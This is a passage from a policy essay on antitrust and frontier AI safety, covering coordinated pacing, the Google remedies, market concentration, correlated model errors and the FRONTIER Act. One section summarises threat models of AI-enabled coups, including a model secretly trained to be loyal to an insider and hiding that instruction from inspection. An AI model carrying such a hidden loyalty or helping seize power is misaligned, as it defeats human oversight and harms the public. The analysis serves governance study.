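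The law leaves developers more room to cooperate in ways that don't slow any of them down. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources. A 1993 statute on joint research already limits the damages companies can face over a project if they notify the government of it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites this statute in its comments to the enforcers. According to Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

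Uncertainty about antitrust law may still discourage developers from cooperating. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* criticises the lack of cooperation among US developers to stop Chinese companies from copying their models' capabilities. A joint defence against copying would be much easier to justify than a joint pause, so clearer guidance from antitrust enforcers might be enough to get it started.

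### The 2026 proposals to slow down

The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a certain level of capability gets built. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause because it aims to choose a speed rather than stop. He also complains that nobody knows how pacing would work. This is a legal problem as well as a political one, because a court can't judge how narrow an agreement is until someone writes it down.

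Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September 2026, proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least enable them.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, publicly agreed with him the same day. Less than a week later, four paying users of AI chatbots sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

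The hard part for the plaintiffs will be proving an agreement. Several executives said publicly that slower progress would be good, but that is not obviously a promise to each other, and Anthropic's later delay looks like its own decision. Still, the lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real, since an essay and a few replies led to it.

AI companies have also asked Congress and the regulators for a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it does not seem to have become law.

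Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption may be seeking "barriers to entry" that protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks.

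An antitrust exemption could hide ordinary collusion. Developers that meet to discuss release dates could also discuss prices, and slowing down would save all of them a lot of money on chips. That is a good reason to keep the exemption narrow and let officials sit in on the talks, but a weaker reason to forbid all agreements, because the danger is no less real when companies have a financial interest in slowing down.

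Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the enforcers. Several favoured a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. A letter would be quicker than a statute and easier to withdraw, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. One expert also doubted that the *Professional Engineers* case allows enforcers to weigh safety against competition at all.

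In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would avoid much of the problem, because developers could obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves. It would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly AI can improve AI, and a way to set the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic took its first steps towards such a law alone. Ferguson's objection still applies, since the required audits would burden a new developer more than Anthropic. Any law would also need the support of an administration that has been hostile to the exemption.

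### Do search and distribution remedies speed up the race?

The remedies against Google are unlikely to add a developer to the frontier, because they bring in too little money to pay for training. The number of developers in the race model, *n*, therefore stays about the same. The remedies are more likely to change how close the existing competitors are and how much each would lose by coming second.

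In the earlier example, the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.6, everyone's capability is public, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Adding a third team at 0.4 would change nothing, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. If a remedy instead raised the runner-up to 0.8, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90%. If it raised the leader to 1, the chance would fall to 60%. In this model, helping a strong challenger therefore increases the risk of disaster, and OpenAI is the challenger best placed to benefit from Google's data and from Android.

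If a developer takes more risks when it is losing, as the experiment on falling behind suggests, helping it catch up could make it more careful, which would partly offset the leader becoming less careful. Neither effect is likely to be large, because search data and placement on phones add little to a model's capability.

The remedies could make developers more or less cautious. If Google can't keep rivals off phones, a developer with the second-best model can still find users, so it would lose less by testing for another month. But Google's default contracts now expire every year. If a phone maker chose its assistant each spring, for example, some developers might rush a release to have something impressive to show by then.

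The clearest added risk comes from products rather than from the race to train better models. The EU's Android decision will give more assistants access to people's messages and apps, including some from developers far behind the frontier. Slowing frontier development would do little to prevent harm from a carelessly designed assistant built on an existing model.

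## Would leaving AI to a few large companies be safer?

Leaving frontier AI to a few large companies could reduce the pressure to race, but it would give those companies a lot of power and everyone else few alternatives. Antitrust remedies aim to increase competition, and their effect on safety depends on whether they spread data, customers or the ability to train dangerous models.

### The case for few developers

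People who favour few developers argue that safety work is expensive and that a company with large profits can afford more of it. A company that is well ahead can also postpone a release without losing its position, and a regulator can watch three companies more closely than thirty. With fewer developers, spies also have fewer places to steal a model from. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) lists better security among the possible benefits of merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence.

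Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, add that a company in a concentrated market may give more weight to the harm its products could do. Suppose an accident with one company's model would frighten customers away from AI in general and cost the industry $10 billion, split by market share. If preventing the accident cost $4 billion, a company with 80% of the market should be willing to pay, because it would otherwise lose $8 billion. One of five equal companies would lose only $2 billion, so it would rather take the risk.

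This argument covers only the harm that the industry itself suffers. If the same accident also cost the public $100 billion, even a monopolist would ignore that cost unless the law made it pay. A monopolist's customers also can't punish it by switching to a more careful rival.

### How have the large developers behaved?

Rich companies don't reliably spend their money on safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on a scale where an A is worth 4, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, including xAI at 0.65 and the French company Mistral at 0.33.

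The largest companies scored better on average, but wealth explains only part of the ranking. Google, with the profits of its search monopoly, scored lower than OpenAI, which loses billions of dollars a quarter. Meta is also very profitable, and its score was half of Anthropic's. On preventing catastrophic loss of control and similar dangers, no company got more than a D+ and six failed. The institute is not a neutral judge, since it called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and its index gives credit for published policies, which large companies have more staff to write.

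The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made their promises conditional on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

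Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is better evidence that a lead allows delay, since the company was ahead at the time. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for safety reasons. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lead lets a company slow down, but the company can just as well use it to get further ahead.

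Hadshar and Davidson see a similar problem between countries. If the United States were far ahead of China, it could slow down later, but a faster American programme might prompt China to speed up too.

Fewer companies are easier to regulate, though perhaps not by much. The US search judgment binds only Google, yet its terms have caused months of argument. A large developer can afford to dispute every detail, and its regulator may depend on it for expertise.

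### Who could check a dominant developer?

Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and these people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could weaken this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the model could keep that loyalty after an army adopted it. Or a few executives could keep the most capable model to themselves and use it for hacking, military planning or political strategy.

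Competition is a good defence against executives with exclusive access, because rival developers would have models of similar strength to help detect and resist an attack. It helps less against a model with a secret loyalty. An army could use a rival's model to inspect the one it was buying, but the inspection might miss a carefully hidden instruction. Competition does almost nothing to stop a head of state who already commands the army's systems.

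Having more developers also means more insiders who could attempt a coup, but an insider at one of six similar developers would have much less power over everyone else than an insider at the only one. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument depends on what future systems will be able to do. Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether a single Western project would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought, the research group that published their paper, labels it a rough research note.

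Vipra and Korinek are more concerned with ordinary economic power. They think the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. If training a model costs $10 billion, a developer with 200 million customers must recover $50 from each, while one with 20 million must recover $500. The larger developer could then favour its own products in other markets, such as legal advice or medical software, and lobby for rules that suit it.

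Three years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still compete at the frontier, so it hasn't become a monopoly. But training costs have kept rising, so Vipra and Korinek may have been wrong only about the timing, or right that the market would settle on a few companies.

Alternatives also make it easier for a government to suspend an unsafe model. If hospitals, banks and ministries all used one developer's model, suspending it would disrupt all of them at once. If three good models were available, most users could be expected to switch within days or weeks. A second and third strong developer would provide most of this benefit, and a tenth would add much less.

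### Do different models fail together?

Spreading customers among several developers protects them best if the developers' models make different mistakes. Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same model or very similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that sharing a method of judging people can look sensible to each organisation and still leave society worse off, because the organisations all make the same errors.

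Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the available models are. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

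Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer looking for a backup to a frontier model will usually pick another of the best models, so the two may share many errors.

Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who use AI to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If every employer uses the same model, the same three quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. When employers used a range of 20 models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would get none. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than it would have if the models' judgments had been independent. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable for the job.

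The researchers also had models mark each other's answers. A model tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A developer that uses a competitor's model to check its own AI agents may therefore get a less independent check than it thinks.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible causes.

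These results may exaggerate how alike the models are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two independent students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. After an adjustment for the difficulty of each question, much of the extra agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than independent models would.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own results, which can hide the similarity they were trying to measure. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, questions that all of them got wrong counted as hard, so the models looked independent. Adding other companies' models made the similarity visible again. The researchers say they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

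For someone relying on a backup model, how much its errors overlap with the first model's matters more than why they overlap. Suppose one model misses 10% of fraudulent payments. If a second model has the same error rate and its errors are independent, 1% of fraudulent payments get past both, but if it misses half of what the first one misses, 5% do. The cause of the overlap matters for competition policy, because if some frauds are hard for every current model to spot, another developer using the same methods won't help.

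Having several developers still protects customers from failures that start inside one company, such as an outage, a theft or a bad update. That protection is weaker when different products use the same model. Once Gemini models power Siri, for example, an attack on Gemini might work on both iPhones and Android phones.

Assistants can also fail together if they rely on one search index. Syndication may make this worse at first, since a scam website that reached the top of Google's results could mislead several companies' assistants at once. Access to Google's index and user-interaction data should eventually reduce this risk by helping rivals build their own indexes.

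### What does each remedy spread?

The risk of spreading AI beyond a few large companies depends on whether doing so lets more companies train a dangerous model, lets more people use existing models, or gives more companies a chance to earn money from AI.

| Measure | Ability to train frontier models | Access to existing models | Commercial opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing Google's search data and results | Very little | Little direct effect | Yes, for assistants and search engines |
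| Limits on Google's default deals | Very little | Easier for phone users to find other assistants | Yes |
| Opening Android to rival assistants | Very little | Yes, including Google's small on-device model | Yes |
| Reopening WhatsApp to rival chatbots | None | Yes, for WhatsApp users | Yes |
| Sale of Chrome (refused) | Very little | Depends on the buyer | Yes, mainly for the buyer |
| Forced publication of a frontier model's weights (hypothetical) | Some, because others could retrain it | Yes, permanently | Yes |

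The most worrying thing to spread to more companies is the ability to train dangerous models. A careless or malicious developer could harm people who never used its product, and other developers' precautions might not prevent that harm. The case for limiting this ability to a few companies is therefore fairly strong, provided that someone can supervise them.

Access is less dangerous when the developer runs the model on its own computers. If a customer starts asking for help with a cyberattack, the developer can refuse and close the account. The developer loses this option if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), because nobody can recall the copies and users can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. Vipra and Korinek accept that open models reduce concentration but warn that such models also make abuse easier.

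The remedies against Google mainly spread commercial opportunity, which gives users alternatives without creating new frontier developers. The risk from assistants that can access people's messages and apps is a reason to test them, but it doesn't justify keeping Google's privileges.

A government could concentrate one of these things and spread another. For example, it could allow a single, closely supervised project to train the largest models, forbid it to sell products, and let many companies compete to build on its work. Vipra and Korinek's idea of regulating frontier developers like public utilities, with equal access for customers, is a partial step in this direction. Power would still be a problem, because whoever ran the project would have the strongest model before anyone else.

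### Pairing competition with safety rules

An authority that orders a dominant company to share data or access with competitors can attach safety conditions. The orders against Google already do this, with privacy audits for companies that receive search data and certification for some assistants on Android. Such conditions work best when they address the risks of what is shared, as these do.

Authorities could ask for more, for example by giving Google's data only to developers that publish a plan for preventing catastrophes. This would put little pressure on frontier developers, because they could give up the data without much damage to their business. A US judge would also struggle to justify the condition as a remedy for Google's contracts.

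The US and EU orders both allow security screening, which is another way to combine the two aims. Screening would matter far more for safety if an authority ever ordered a company to share model weights or large amounts of computing power.

If common rules cover all frontier developers, antitrust orders don't need to include safety duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill would place more duties on larger developers, based on their size over the previous three years.

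| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an independent audit every year |
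| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continually whether its precautions are adequate |

A regulator could therefore focus on the few largest developers without keeping others out of the market. This rebuts much of the claim that supervision requires a concentrated industry.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a final one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order.

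Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bill sets a similar bar for danger, such as more than $1 billion in damage, but would make the department persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Going through a court helps protect a company from a government that wants to punish it for political reasons, but it might take too long if a model was already attacking computer systems.

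The drafts also differ on who checks the developers. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the government but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. More competition among evaluators could therefore make AI less safe. The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers prove their independence from the industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had assessed turned out to lack adequate precautions. Developers would still choose their own verifiers, so verifiers would still have some incentive to be lenient.

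### Do safety rules protect the incumbents?

Rules that apply to everyone can still favour large companies. A $5 million audit would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that Anthropic's draft bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold does cover smaller companies over time, because computing power gets cheaper every year.

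Safety advocates called the same draft too weak. Both complaints could be right, and together they are more worrying than either alone, because a law that covered many startups but made it hard to block any model would suit a large developer. This doesn't prove that Anthropic intended that result. The company has told lawmakers it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

Like Anthropic, another frontier developer has drafted rules for its own industry. Its blueprint, described in Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would turn three states' AI laws into federal law and then prevent states from adding to them. A single national standard would save both small and large companies money, but it would also protect the large ones from stricter state laws. Karpf objects more generally to letting the industry regulate itself, although he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition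 can start a race to the bottom.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reasonably reply, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying the rules to large AI investments lets "smaller innovators" avoid unnecessary red tape. The bill's basic threshold is ten times higher than the one in Anthropic's draft, and the government would review it at least every two years. A startup that had spent $300 million would have to publish reports on any frontier model but would not need an annual audit.

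Exempting small companies leaves gaps, however. A developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as large, so a well-funded laboratory could spend $5 billion on training and avoid the audit because it had not started selling anything. The government could also raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model could fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

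A better rule might use spending and computing power to decide which companies to examine, and then base the heavier duties on what their models can do. A small company whose model could help design a biological weapon would face the same restrictions as OpenAI, and a large company with a harmless model would face few. For this to be fair, small companies would need cheap or publicly funded tests, since showing that their models were safe would otherwise be expensive.

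Neither approach is close to becoming federal law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in a House committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's latest proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.
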